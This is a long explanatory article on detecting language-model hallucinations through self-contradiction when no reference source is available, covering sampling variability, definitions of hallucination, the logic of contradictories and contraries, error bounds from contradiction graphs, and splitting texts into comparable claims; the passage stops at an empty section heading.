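# Self-contradiction as a sign of hallucination when there is no reference to check against

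## Hallucinations, claims and checking without a reference

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. These falsehoods are usually called hallucinations. A reader with a trustworthy source can check the text against it, but often no such source is available, or looking up every date would take longer than writing the text from scratch. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of error in the model's own output, and self-contradiction is one of them. If a model gives 1955 as a person's year of birth in one sentence and 1960 in another, a reader can tell that at least one is wrong without looking the person up.

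Checking for self-contradiction requires two statements to compare. Sometimes a single answer contains both. If it doesn't, the user can ask the model the same question again, which helps only because its answer can differ the second time.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the process as a loop that runs one token at a time. The step from scores to probabilities uses the softmax function, which *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives with its usual adjustment, the temperature T:

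$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token i and $p_i$ is its probability. T is a positive number that whoever runs the model can set.

Suppose a model has just written "He was born in" and only three continuations matter: 1955, 1960 and 1948, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. (A real year may take more than one token, but that makes no important difference here.) At temperature T = 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5, the probability of 1955 rises to 87%, and at T = 2 it falls to 51%, with 31% and 19% for the other two. As T approaches 0, nearly all the probability moves to the top token. Always choosing the top token is called greedy decoding. Very high temperatures make all tokens almost equally likely.

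Sampling at any temperature above zero leaves some chance of picking an unlikely token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) roughly estimates that if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, an answer of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one of them. The model then conditions everything that follows on that token, so a date picked by chance early in a biography can lead the model to generate later dates and ages that fit it.

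Two answers are more likely to differ when the model spreads its probability over many possible words. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text mentions Messi many times will put most of the probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", it will spread the probability over many professions, and the one it samples will probably be false.

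Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Since a person has only one birthday, someone who didn't know Kalai's could still tell that at least two of the answers were wrong. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn, but comparing the answers would not reveal that.

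Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should make the answers identical. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a Thinking Machines post of September 2025, Horace He describes giving Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The texts varied because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order changes with the number of requests the server is handling. Once He fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical. People who resample answers to check them don't rely on this variation and deliberately set the temperature above 0.

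### Factual error and unfaithfulness

Researchers have used the word "hallucination" for different faults. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any statement in a summary that the source document does not support, even if it is true. As people began to ask models questions without supplying a document, the word came to mean fluent content that is wrong about the world. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes the Merriam-Webster definition, which uses this later sense of a "plausible but false or misleading response" from an AI.

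An answer can be factually correct and still unfaithful to the text a model was given. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text. Surveys such as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) call the two standards factuality and faithfulness. Judging faithfulness requires the document, so there is always a reference to check against. Factual errors are harder to judge when there is nothing to consult, and this is where contradictions are most useful. A hallucination in this sense is a false claim that a model states as fact.

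"States as fact" excludes a short story the user requested and an answer of "I don't know". Liu and colleagues argue that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, so a model that calls 1955 the probable year and later calls 1960 possible has not contradicted itself.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of tests from Meta, count as hallucination only what is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the user's input. Suppose a model whose training data stop in September 2023 replies that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. Since the 2024 Paris games that has been false, but Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination, because it agrees with what the model learned. They also exempt any content that some part of the training data supports. So if web pages in the training data disagree about a person's year of birth, a model could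 state both years and contradict itself without hallucinating in their sense, even though at least one of the years is false. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures. Readers therefore need to know which definition was used to interpret a claim that a method "catches" some percentage of hallucinations.

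### Claims, entailment and contradiction

Whole sentences are often too large to judge because they can contain several claims, each of which can be true or false by itself. *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023), a study from ETH Zurich, includes a description of the computer scientist William T. Freeman in which ChatGPT wrote, "He was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States." When the researchers had ChatGPT produce the statement again, it gave the year as 1960. This contradicts the year but not the country, so it is more useful to judge the year, the day and the country as separate claims.

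To compare two statements, researchers use three labels from natural language inference, an older task in which a program decides how a hypothesis relates to a premise. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if the two cannot both be true, and neutral otherwise. If the premise is the sentence about Freeman, "He was born in 1955" is labeled entailment, "He was born in 1960" is labeled contradiction, and "He teaches at MIT" is labeled neutral, since a birth date doesn't determine where someone works.

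One claim can entail another without the reverse being true. Someone born on 15 August 1955 was born in 1955, but the year does not fix the day. In the Feynman texts, "born in Queens, New York" entails "born in New York City" because Queens is a borough of the city, so the two versions agree although the words differ. A program that only compared strings would report a conflict. The detector, the program or model that decides whether two claims contradict each other, has to account for such facts and for whether two sentences are about different people or different years. Mündler and colleagues reduce this to a yes-or-no decision about contradiction, with entailment and neutrality both counting as no.

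### A biography and no source

Suppose a user asks a model for a biography of a minor scientist and receives a page of confident prose, the delivered text. The user has no encyclopaedia entry or archive to check it against, only the page and perhaps access to the model. A reference-free check works under these conditions because it uses only model output, with no source text, database or known answer. Manakul and colleagues call this "zero-resource". Bang and colleagues argue that judging factuality requires an oracle, meaning some authority outside the model. A reference-free check has none, so it cannot do everything a fact-checker does. It can show that certain statements are not all true, but not which of them is true.

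The user can look for contradictions within the delivered text. For example, a page might say that the scientist was born in 1955 and that she was 40 in 1990. Finding this contradiction takes only careful reading and some subtraction. But a short biography mentions most facts only once, so the text contains nothing to check them against.

Contradictions can also appear between resampled answers. The user asks the same model the same question again, with the words sampled at random, and compares the new answers with the delivered text. Every claim can then have a counterpart, but this takes extra queries, and the new answer may be wrong where the delivered claim is right. Alansari and Luqman, who sort hallucination detection methods into five families, say that checks of this kind can find inconsistencies without outside evidence, but are weak at detecting subtle factual errors and depend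 heavily on the wording of the question and the sampling method.

The idea of comparing samples came from work on reasoning. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model solve each problem 40 times and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the technique can work even for a model that is right only 30% of the time, because its correct answers match while its wrong ones vary. Wang and colleagues noted that their method needed a fixed set of possible answers, but suggested it might extend to open text with some measure of "whether two answers agree or contradict each other". In 2023 Manakul and colleagues measured how well a passage agreed with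 further samples, and Mündler and colleagues looked for outright contradiction between pairs of sentences.

### Scoring a check

Researchers test a check by running it on claims whose truth people have established by other means and counting how many it judges correctly. For example, a text might contain 100 claims, 20 of them false, and a detector might flag 15 claims.

| | False claims | True claims | Total |
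|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 77 | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, here 12 of 15, or 80%. Recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. A user who accepts every unflagged claim will therefore accept eight false ones.

Many detectors score how suspect each claim is, and someone must choose the threshold for flagging a claim. Lowering the threshold flags more claims, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random error as more suspect than a random correct answer, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC can also be calculated for a detector that gives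 only yes-or-no results, like the one in the table. The 20 false and 80 true claims form 1,600 pairs of one false and one true claim. The detector flags only the false claim in 924 pairs (12 × 77) and treats both claims alike in 652, so its AUROC is (924 + 652/2) / 1,600, or about 0.78.

Precision depends on how common errors are, so a published figure can mislead unless the share of errors in the text is also known. If the same detector runs on 1,000 claims of which only 20 are false, it still catches 12, but at the same false alarm rate it also flags about 37 of the 980 true claims. Precision drops from 80% to about 25%, while recall and AUROC do not change. Precision is higher when errors are common. Manakul and colleagues had people label 1,908 sentences from Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, and 1,392 of them (73%) contained something false. Flagging sentences at random would reach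 73% precision on that collection. GPT-3 is an old model and its error rate is no guide to current ones, although Kalai and colleagues reported in September 2025 that the latest systems still hallucinated.

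## When a contradiction proves an error

Every check for self-contradiction relies on the law of non-contradiction. In Aristotle's wording, nothing can both have a property and lack it at the same time and in the same respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* separates three versions of the law in his writing: one about things in the world, one about what a person can believe, and one about assertions, which holds that "opposite assertions cannot be true at the same time". A check on generated text needs only the version about assertions, so it does not depend on whether a language model believes anything, which philosophers dispute.

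Take the two years of birth that Mündler and colleagues got from ChatGPT for William T. Freeman. Let A be "Freeman was born in 1955" and B be "Freeman was born in 1960". Nobody is born twice, so A and B cannot both be true, and at least one must be false:

$$\neg(A \land B) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg A \lor \neg B$$

The "or" on the right includes the case in which both are false. The argument doesn't require a document about Freeman, but it relies on a fact about births and assumes that the two sentences are about the same man and mean what they seem to mean. If any of these assumptions is false, the proof fails.

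### What the two claims must share

Aristotle built the conditions into the law because people had already produced apparent counterexamples. Heraclitus pointed out that sea water is both healthy and unhealthy, which is true because it is good for fish and bad for humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) treats this as a missing qualification. Similarly, "It is raining" can be true in Seattle and false in Palo Alto at the same moment. In both cases, adding the missing words removes the conflict.

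Two claims contradict each other only if they are about the same thing, and sharing a word is not enough. A man can be a pitcher and not a pitcher if the word means a baseball player in one sentence and a jug in the other. Two different birth years for John Smith can both be correct if they belong to two people with that name. Researchers who collect sentence pairs to train and test detectors met this problem early. *A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean* and *A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean* contradict each other if both describe the same sinking, but not if they describe two. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) shows that it doesn't work for annotators to always assume a shared event or to never assume one. If they never do, the boat sentences don't contradict each other, and if they always do, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the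 US Supreme Court contradicts a sentence about somebody's lunch, because no single event is both.

The 2015 project avoided this problem by having annotators work from concrete descriptions of images. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) extended the task to more abstract writing, such as government documents, and annotators still agreed well, which surprised the researchers. Some disagreement remained. For *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), an expert sorted several hundred sentence pairs by the likely cause of annotators' disagreement and attributed about 12% to coreference alone, meaning doubt over whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Resampling usually ensures that both answers are about the same subject, since they respond to the same question, but it does not help if the question contains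 a name that several people share.

Two statements that seem to contradict each other can both be true if they refer to different times. "Britain's prime minister is Boris Johnson" was true in 2021, and "Britain's prime minister is Rishi Sunak" was true in 2023, so an article that gives both with their dates is consistent. If a model produces both in the present tense on the same day, they conflict, and at least one is false because it is out of date. Sentences often don't specify a time, and the 2022 study of disagreement lists this as another reason annotators split between "neutral" and "contradiction".

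The law of non-contradiction also applies to predictions. Aristotle's example was a sea battle that will or will not take place tomorrow. Some philosophers doubt that either prediction is true today, but they cannot both come true. If a model predicts that a bridge will first open in 2030 and then predicts 2032, at least one prediction is wrong, even though no source could yet show which.

Two statements contradict each other only if they use their terms in the same sense. One example from Mündler and colleagues comes close to failing this condition. ChatGPT described the PlayStation 4 as the eighth generation of consoles "in the PlayStation series" and then as the fourth. The PlayStation 4 belongs to the eighth generation of home consoles across all manufacturers, and it is the fourth PlayStation. The descriptions contradict each other only because of the words "in the PlayStation series,"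 without which both could be true.

Two different birth years for the same person can both be correct. George Washington was born on 11 February 1731 by the calendar that the British colonies then used, in which the year began on 25 March, and on 22 February 1732 by the modern calendar. A detector that has learned that a person has only one birth date would flag these two correct statements as a contradiction.

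Whether two statements contradict each other can depend on their scope. "The whole crew died" contradicts "the cook survived" if the cook belonged to the crew, but "almost the whole crew died" does not. People leave out such limits in ordinary speech. In *Consistency and Inconsistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logical Reasoning*, Bradley Dowden gives the example of Jack, who says that nobody got an A on a test but that she did. This is a contradiction if taken literally, but any listener understands "nobody else". A negative word doesn't prove a contradiction either. "Some of her papers are about vision" and "some of her papers are not about vision" are both true of anyone who has written papers on vision and on another subject.

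### Claims the model does not assert

A contradiction shows an error in a text only if the text itself asserts both claims. Suppose a biography reads, "The parish register gives 1955, but her passport gives 1960." At least one of the documents is wrong, but the biography is accurate if it reports them correctly. Likewise, a short story does not assert its characters' lies, and a text does not assert a supposition such as "if she was born in 1960, she was still a child when the war began".

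Refusing to assert something also differs from denying it, though English often uses the same words for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contradiction gives an example from the 2000 US election. One speaker predicts that Bush or Gore will win, and another replies, "That's not so: Bush or Gore or Nader will be elected." Bush's election made both statements true. The second speaker was objecting that nobody could yet rule out Nader. Similarly, if a model writes in one answer that a scientist was born in 1955 and in a second answer that nobody can be sure of the year, the two answers give a reason to doubt 1955 but do not prove an error.

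### Premises that nobody wrote down

Dowden notes that whether two sentences are inconsistent can depend on what else one assumes. "Everybody left the room" and "John is still in the room" are inconsistent if John is a person, but not if he is a teddy bear. The Freeman pair also relies on an unstated assumption, that a person is born only once, which is as safe as any. Other assumptions look as safe but are false. "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911" conflict only if one assumes that nobody wins twice, but she won for physics and then for chemistry.

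When a checker supplies a premise to derive a contradiction, it helps to write the premise down and treat it as one more claim. The three claims about Curie cannot all be true, but the false one is the checker's own premise that nobody wins a Nobel Prize twice. A contradiction that depends on the checker's premise proves the model wrong only if that premise is true.

Several kinds of answer pairs often look contradictory even though both answers can be true. "Born in Boston" and "born in the United States" differ only in detail, because the first entails the second, assuming Boston is the one in Massachusetts rather than the one in Lincolnshire, England. An open question can also have many right answers. Asked to name a city on the Danube, a model may correctly answer Vienna once and Budapest the next time. The same two answers would contradict each other if the question were which city on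 the Danube is the largest. A detector therefore needs to see the question as well as the answers to judge whether they conflict.

Contradictions are harder to judge when they involve vague or evaluative words. ChatGPT called Freeman "renowned". If another answer called him little known to the public, no fact would settle whether both could be right until someone decided how many people, and which people, must have heard of him for each description to apply. In an experiment by Alxatib and Pelletier, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes, most participants accepted that a man just short of six feet was "tall and not tall", but rejected each half of the phrase separately. Some philosophers think the participants misunderstood the word "tall", while others think they were using an apparent contradiction to convey that the man was a borderline case.

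A minority of philosophers, the dialetheists, hold that some contradictions are true. Their main examples are paradoxes such as "This sentence is not true", and some of them add borderline cases of vague words. Most philosophers reject the view. Timothy Smiley compared dialetheism to special relativity, which agrees with Newtonian physics in familiar cases and departs from it at the margins. Dates, places and quantities are familiar cases, so a person checking them in a biography need not take sides. Vague verdicts such as "renowned" are better left out of a check meant to prove an error.

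To prove an error, a checker should look hard for a reasonable reading on which both claims are true, because the contradiction is proof only if there is no such reading. This follows the principle of charity that philosophers recommend, which is to prefer the interpretation that makes the most sense of what someone said. With a human author, the principle rests on the assumption that the person meant one coherent thing. That assumption is weaker for a program that samples its text token by token, so a charitable checker will explain away some genuine errors, though a strict one will report errors that aren't there.

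### When both claims are false

Logicians distinguish two ways in which claims can conflict. Two claims are contradictories if they cannot both be true and cannot both be false, and contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false (*The Traditional Square of Opposition*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997). "The house is all green" and "the house is not all green" are contradictories. "The house is all green" and "the house is all blue" are contraries, since the house could be white. In the three-label scheme that detectors use, the label "contradiction" covers both.

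Freeman was born in 1957. The table shows which claims would be true for that birth year and for each of the two that ChatGPT gave.

| If the true year is | "Born in 1955" | "Born in 1960" | "Not born in 1955" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | true | false | false |
| 1960 | false | true | true |
| 1957 | false | false | true |

"Born in 1955" and "not born in 1955" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true whatever the person's birth year. "Born in 1955" and "born in 1960" are contraries, which can both be false. ChatGPT made both of these claims about someone born in 1957, so both were wrong. This is common. Both sentences were false in 63.1% of the ChatGPT contradictions that Mündler and colleagues annotated.

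Disproving one of two conflicting claims does not establish the other, because both may be false. If a model gives Freeman's birth year as 1955 and then as 1960, ruling out 1955 does not show that 1960 is right. The inference does work for a yes-or-no question. If a model answers "yes" and then "no" to whether Freeman was born in 1955, one answer is right, and ruling out either establishes the other.

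The more possible answers there are, the less a contradiction reveals about the truth. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and picks two different dates at random from the 365 days of an ordinary year. The chance that neither is right is 363/365, or about 99.5%. Real models do not guess uniformly, and one with partial information about the date will do better. But when a model gives conflicting names, dates or figures, a reader should take seriously the possibility that all of them are wrong.

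Some pairs of claims look like contradictories but can both be false. Aristotle's example was "Socrates is sick" and "Socrates is well". Every living person is one or the other, but if Socrates does not exist, both claims are false. The same problem arises with language models, which sometimes invent people, books and court cases. If a model cites an article that nobody wrote, and says in one answer that it appeared in *Nature* and in another that it appeared elsewhere, both claims are false, even though one of them would be true of any real article. Philosophers have argued for over a century about the plain denial, "the article did not appear in *Nature*". Aristotle would count it as true, because a thing that does not exist did not appear anywhere, while Frege and Strawson held that such a sentence is neither true nor false. On either view, a reader who accepts the denial in place of the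 original claim still believes the article exists.

### More than two claims

Looking at claims two at a time can miss an error. Suppose a biography gives a scientist's year of birth as 1960 and the year she graduated as 1975, and adds that she graduated at 20. Any two of these can be true together:

- Born in 1960 and graduated in 1975: she was 14 or 15, which is unusual but possible.
- Born in 1960 and graduated at 20: she graduated in 1980 or 1981.
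- Graduated in 1975 at the age of 20: she was born in 1954 or 1955.

The three claims cannot all be true, but a detector that compares pairs would correctly find no contradiction in any pair, and the biography would pass. Logicians call such a set jointly inconsistent. Dowden's example is that Lincoln is taller than Jones, Jones is taller than Shorty, and Shorty is taller than Lincoln. Any two of these claims are consistent. The same construction works with four people or forty, so no fixed group size guarantees that a checker will find every contradiction. Checking larger groups also takes more work. Thirty claims form 435 pairs but 4,060 groups of three.

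A text can be consistent even if every sentence in it is false. Dowden's example is "Abraham Lincoln is my mother" and "Abraham Lincoln is your mother", which don't contradict each other.

When a checker finds several contradictions, it is tempting to count each as a separate error. That can overcount, because one false claim may conflict with many true ones. Drawing the claims as a graph gives the correct minimum. Make each claim a point and join two points with a line if the claims contradict each other. Take five claims about one woman:

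- A: She was born in 1955.
- B: She was ten in 1970.
- C: She turned 21 in 1981.
- D: She never married.
- E: Her husband ran the laboratory.

A contradicts B and C, which agree with each other, and D contradicts E. The graph has three lines, A–B, A–C and D–E. At least one end of every line must be a false claim, since otherwise two contradictory claims would both be true. So the false claims, whichever they are, form a set that touches every line. Mathematicians call such a set a vertex cover. If $F$ is the set of false claims and $\tau(G)$ is the size of the smallest vertex cover of the graph $G$, then

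$$|F| \ge \tau(G)$$

Here A touches two of the lines, and either D or E touches the third, so two claims are enough to touch all three lines. One claim is not enough, because A–B and D–E share no claim. The three contradictions therefore prove at least two errors, but they set no upper limit. If the woman was born in 1950 and her husband never ran a laboratory, all five claims are false.

For a short text, the smallest cover is easy to find by eye. For a long one, a quick method is to keep picking contradictory pairs that share no claim with any pair already picked, until none are left. If this gives $m$ pairs, the smallest cover has between $m$ and $2m$ claims. It can have more than $m$, as with the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. They all contradict each other, so the method picks only one pair, but at least two of the dates are false. A jointly inconsistent group,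 such as the three claims about graduation, can be included as a single line joining all three claims, at least one of which is false.

The smallest cover does not identify the false claims. A conflicts with both B and C, but A could still be true and the other two false. If each claim independently has a 20% chance of being false, ruling out the combinations that the contradictions forbid raises the chance that A is false to about 86%, and the chance that B is false to 31%. But the claims may not be independent. A model conditions later dates on earlier ones, so B and C may agree only because C followed from B, in which case their agreement is not independent evidence against A.

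### Where the error lies

A contradiction proves that at least one of the claims compared is false, but how useful this is to a reader depends on where the claims came from. If both are in the delivered text, that text contains an error. When a year and an age conflict, for example, the reader may not know which to remove but can be certain that at least one is wrong.

When a claim in the delivered text contradicts one in a resampled answer, the delivered text may still be entirely correct. Mündler and colleagues point to such a case in their own data, a pair of sentences about the television series *Black Mirror* in which the first was right and the second wrong. Dowden notes that refuting a statement, unlike contradicting it, requires being right. A resampled answer has no more authority than the delivered text, so contradicting the text is not enough to refute it.

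Suppose that A, B and D are claims in the delivered text and that C and E come from a second answer. The five claims together still contain at least two errors, but only one line in the graph, A–B, connects two claims in the delivered text. The lines A–C and D–E do not require an error in the text, because C and E could both be false. The guaranteed minimum number of errors in the delivered text is therefore the size of the smallest cover for the lines between its own claims, which here is one. If a text has no internal contradictions, this minimum is zero, however many resampled answers disagree with it.

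This limits a claim that Mündler and colleagues make for their repair method, that deleting the conflicting information from a contradictory pair of sentences always makes the pair less false. The claim is true of the pair, because at least one of the two sentences was wrong, but the user receives only one of them. In Freeman's case, the repair removed a false year, leaving "William T. Freeman was born in the United States." Where the delivered sentence was right and the resampled one wrong, as with *Black Mirror*, the repair removes a true statement and corrects no error in the text.

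When information is inconsistent, Dowden advises giving up the claim with the least support. If it is unclear which claim that is, Dowden advises looking for more information, which further comparison of the two sentences will not provide.

### A flagged pair is not yet a proof

The argument so far assumes that the claims really contradict each other. In practice a detector decides whether they do, and detectors make mistakes, often on near misses like those above. A flag is therefore only evidence of a contradiction, and its strength depends on the detector's precision.

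A person checking a text usually wants to know the share of flagged claims that are false, but a published precision figure may instead give the share of flagged pairs that are real contradictions. The two can differ a good deal. Let $\pi$ be the share of flagged pairs that are real contradictions, $r$ the chance that the delivered claim is the false one (or one of two false ones) when the contradiction is real, and $b$ the chance that it is false anyway when the flag is a mistake. Then

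$$P(\text{delivered claim is false} \mid \text{flag}) = \pi r + (1-\pi)\,b$$

Mündler and colleagues measured a $\pi$ of about 84% when ChatGPT checked its own sentences. If $r$ is 80% and $b$ is 20%, values chosen for illustration, about 70% of flagged claims are false. A user who deleted every flagged claim would then delete a true one about three times in ten, even though 84% of the contradictions were real.

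A flagged contradiction is stronger evidence of an error in the delivered text when both claims appear there, because a real contradiction means at least one of them is false. If 84% of flags are again correct, and each claim has a 20% chance of being false when the flag is mistaken, the chance that the pair contains at least one false claim is about 90%. In the other 10% or so of cases, the flag is mistaken and both claims are true.

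The graph is subject to the same doubt, since any of its lines could be a false flag. If a detector drew the lines A–B, A–C and D–E, there are at least two errors provided that D–E and at least one of the other two are real contradictions. If each flag is right 84% of the time, independently, the probability of that is 0.84 × (1 − 0.16²), or about 82%. The conclusion depends on D–E but needs only one of A–B and A–C, so a checker with time to reread only one pair should reread D–E.

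Some doubt can remain even after a person rereads the sentences. Mündler and colleagues had three annotators judge whether sentence pairs contradicted each other, with two annotators on each pair. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for the agreement expected by chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.89 and 0.83 for the two pairs of annotators. The annotators then discussed the cases on which they differed. They still disagreed on a few, which the researchers attributed to the subjective nature of the cases, and for those the researchers used one annotator's label. Any precision figure for a detector depends on judgements like these about which contradictions are real.

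## Splitting a text into claims that can be compared

Before a detector can compare two statements, someone has to choose how much text each one covers. Software can easily split a text into sentences, but a sentence often contains several claims, as the one about Freeman's birth did. In the descriptions that Mündler and colleagues collected from four models, a sentence contained 1.6 facts on average, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports about five claims per sentence when a language model does the splitting. The gap reflects both the different texts and how finely each method divides them.

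One false claim makes the whole sentence false. When Bouchard and colleagues graded biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash against Wikipedia, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences. Deleting every false sentence will therefore delete many true claims. Sentences are also harder to grade. Agreement between two grading models, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78 to 0.84 on claims but only 0.63 to 0.70 on sentences.

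A single score for the whole answer is even coarser. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) uses the question "Who is George Orwell?" to argue that such a score cannot show which claims in a long reply are right.

### Units smaller than a sentence

Mündler and colleagues used a small extraction program to turn sentences into triples. For example, "He was born on August 15, 1955" becomes "He", "was born" and the date. Triples are useful for resampling because a model can fill the gap left by removing the date. But they can lose context. "She was director from 1960 to 1971" is easily reduced to "she", "was" and "director", and without the years it appears to contradict a sentence that names someone else as director in 1975. *TriQua* (2026) adds qualifiers to triples to keep such context.

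An atomic claim is a short sentence that makes one statement. Much recent work uses this unit, often with a splitting prompt from FActScore, a tool for checking biographies against Wikipedia. Detectors trained on natural language inference take sentences as input, so they can be applied to atomic claims directly. How finely to split a text is a matter of judgement. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example "Nobuhiro was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan", which a splitter might return as one claim although it contains a year and a place. The paper allows up to three questions per claim to cover details left unsplit.

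A checker can also turn each claim into a question with a short answer and compare the answers instead of the statements. In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) tag the names, numbers and similar words in a sentence and have a small model write one question for each. Their example is "Argentina won the World Cup in the years, 1978, 1986 and 2006." The question about the years gets the answer 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the comparison correctly marks a mismatch. But because the three years are checked together, the two correct years are marked along with the wrong one.

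### One biography, claim by claim

Suppose a model writes this about a botanist, invented here for illustration:

> Helen Marsh was a Scottish botanist, born in Perth in 1921. She joined the botanic garden in Edinburgh in 1948 and became its director twelve years later. Her charming book on mosses, which she wrote there, is still a delight, and plants fascinated her all her life.

A careful splitter could produce eight claims.

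| Claim to compare | Words in the biography |
|---|---|
| Helen Marsh was Scottish. | "a Scottish botanist" |
| Helen Marsh was a botanist. | "a Scottish botanist" |
| Helen Marsh was born in Perth. | "born in Perth in 1921" |
| Helen Marsh was born in 1921. | "born in Perth in 1921" |
| Helen Marsh joined the botanic garden in Edinburgh in 1948. | "She joined the botanic garden" |
| Helen Marsh became director of the botanic garden in Edinburgh in 1960. | "became its director twelve years later" |
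| Helen Marsh wrote a book on mosses. | "Her charming book on mosses" |
| Helen Marsh wrote her book on mosses at the botanic garden in Edinburgh. | "which she wrote there" |

Each claim has to make sense on its own, so the splitter replaces "she" with Helen Marsh, and "its" and "there" with the garden. It also replaces "twelve years later" with 1960, by adding 12 to 1948. If another answer has her joining in 1950 and taking over twelve years later, the checker will find two contradictions, even though the answers differ only in when she joined.

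The splitter can also add too much. If a biography says only "born in Perth", the splitter might expand this to "born in Perth, Scotland". The model probably meant that, but the biography doesn't rule out the Australian city, so checking the longer version would test a claim the model didn't make. The splitter can also split too far. If it separates the year 1948 from the event, the resulting claim, "something happened to Helen Marsh in 1948", gives a detector nothing to compare.

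The splitter discards opinions, such as that the book is a delight. Bouchard and colleagues likewise kept only objective claims when they tested their claim-level checks. The splitter also discards the claim about her fascination with plants, since it is true of nearly every botanist and another answer is unlikely to contradict it. It still has to extract any factual claims from the opinions before discarding them, because "her charming book on mosses" contains the claim that she wrote one.

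### Finding the counterpart

Suppose the same question, asked again, produces this answer: "Helen Marsh (1923–1999) was a botanist from Scotland. She ran Edinburgh's botanic garden from 1960 and had two daughters." Matching means finding the words in this answer that cover the same detail as each claim in the biography. A matcher has to pair "born in 1921" with the 1923 in brackets, though the word "born" is missing, and "became director of" with "ran". This answer doesn't give the year she joined the garden, and a matcher that relied on shared words might wrongly pair 1948 with 1960 because both sentences mention the garden.

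Comparing every claim in an answer with every claim in the other sampled answers takes a lot of computation. Bouchard and colleagues had about 25 claims per answer and ten further answers to each question, so this would have taken about 6,250 comparisons per question. They left it out of their experiments and instead compared each claim with each further answer as a whole, which takes about 250 comparisons and doesn't require splitting the further answers into claims. *SeSE* (2025) similarly avoids claim-to-claim matching by linking each claim to the sampled answers that entail it.

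Sentence-to-sentence matching paired each sentence with the best-scoring sentence in the other answer. This made sense when the score measured support, but not when it measured the absence of contradiction, because an unrelated sentence contradicts nothing and could score best. In the example, a sentence about the two daughters would score higher than the one that gives 1923. That is probably why the version that scored the absence of contradiction did no better than guessing on answers about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.50 for all five models. A matcher should first find the sentence on the same subject, then check whether the two conflict.

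Asking a question about each claim avoids the search for matching claims, because two answers to one question address the same point, but the result then depends on how the question is worded. Bouchard and colleagues discuss the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor." Asked for her profession, a model may correctly answer "comedian" or "writer" instead, while "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" reveals the expected answer. In their tests, the best question-based check on claims reached an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.65, depending on the model and topic, against 0.67 to 0.79 for comparing claims with whole answers.

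*DECK* (Chauhan, June 2026) says that matching claims across samples that paraphrase or reorder their content is an open problem. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (July 2026) describes the correspondence between claims as "neither one-to-one nor context-free", since one answer may split, merge or restate the claims in another, and leaves long texts to future work. *TriQua* (August 2026) improves the units being compared but doesn't match them across samples. Comparing each claim with whole answers remains the most practical way around the problem, but it gives a score for each claim without identifying the sentence that conflicts with it.

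### Contradicted, supported or not mentioned

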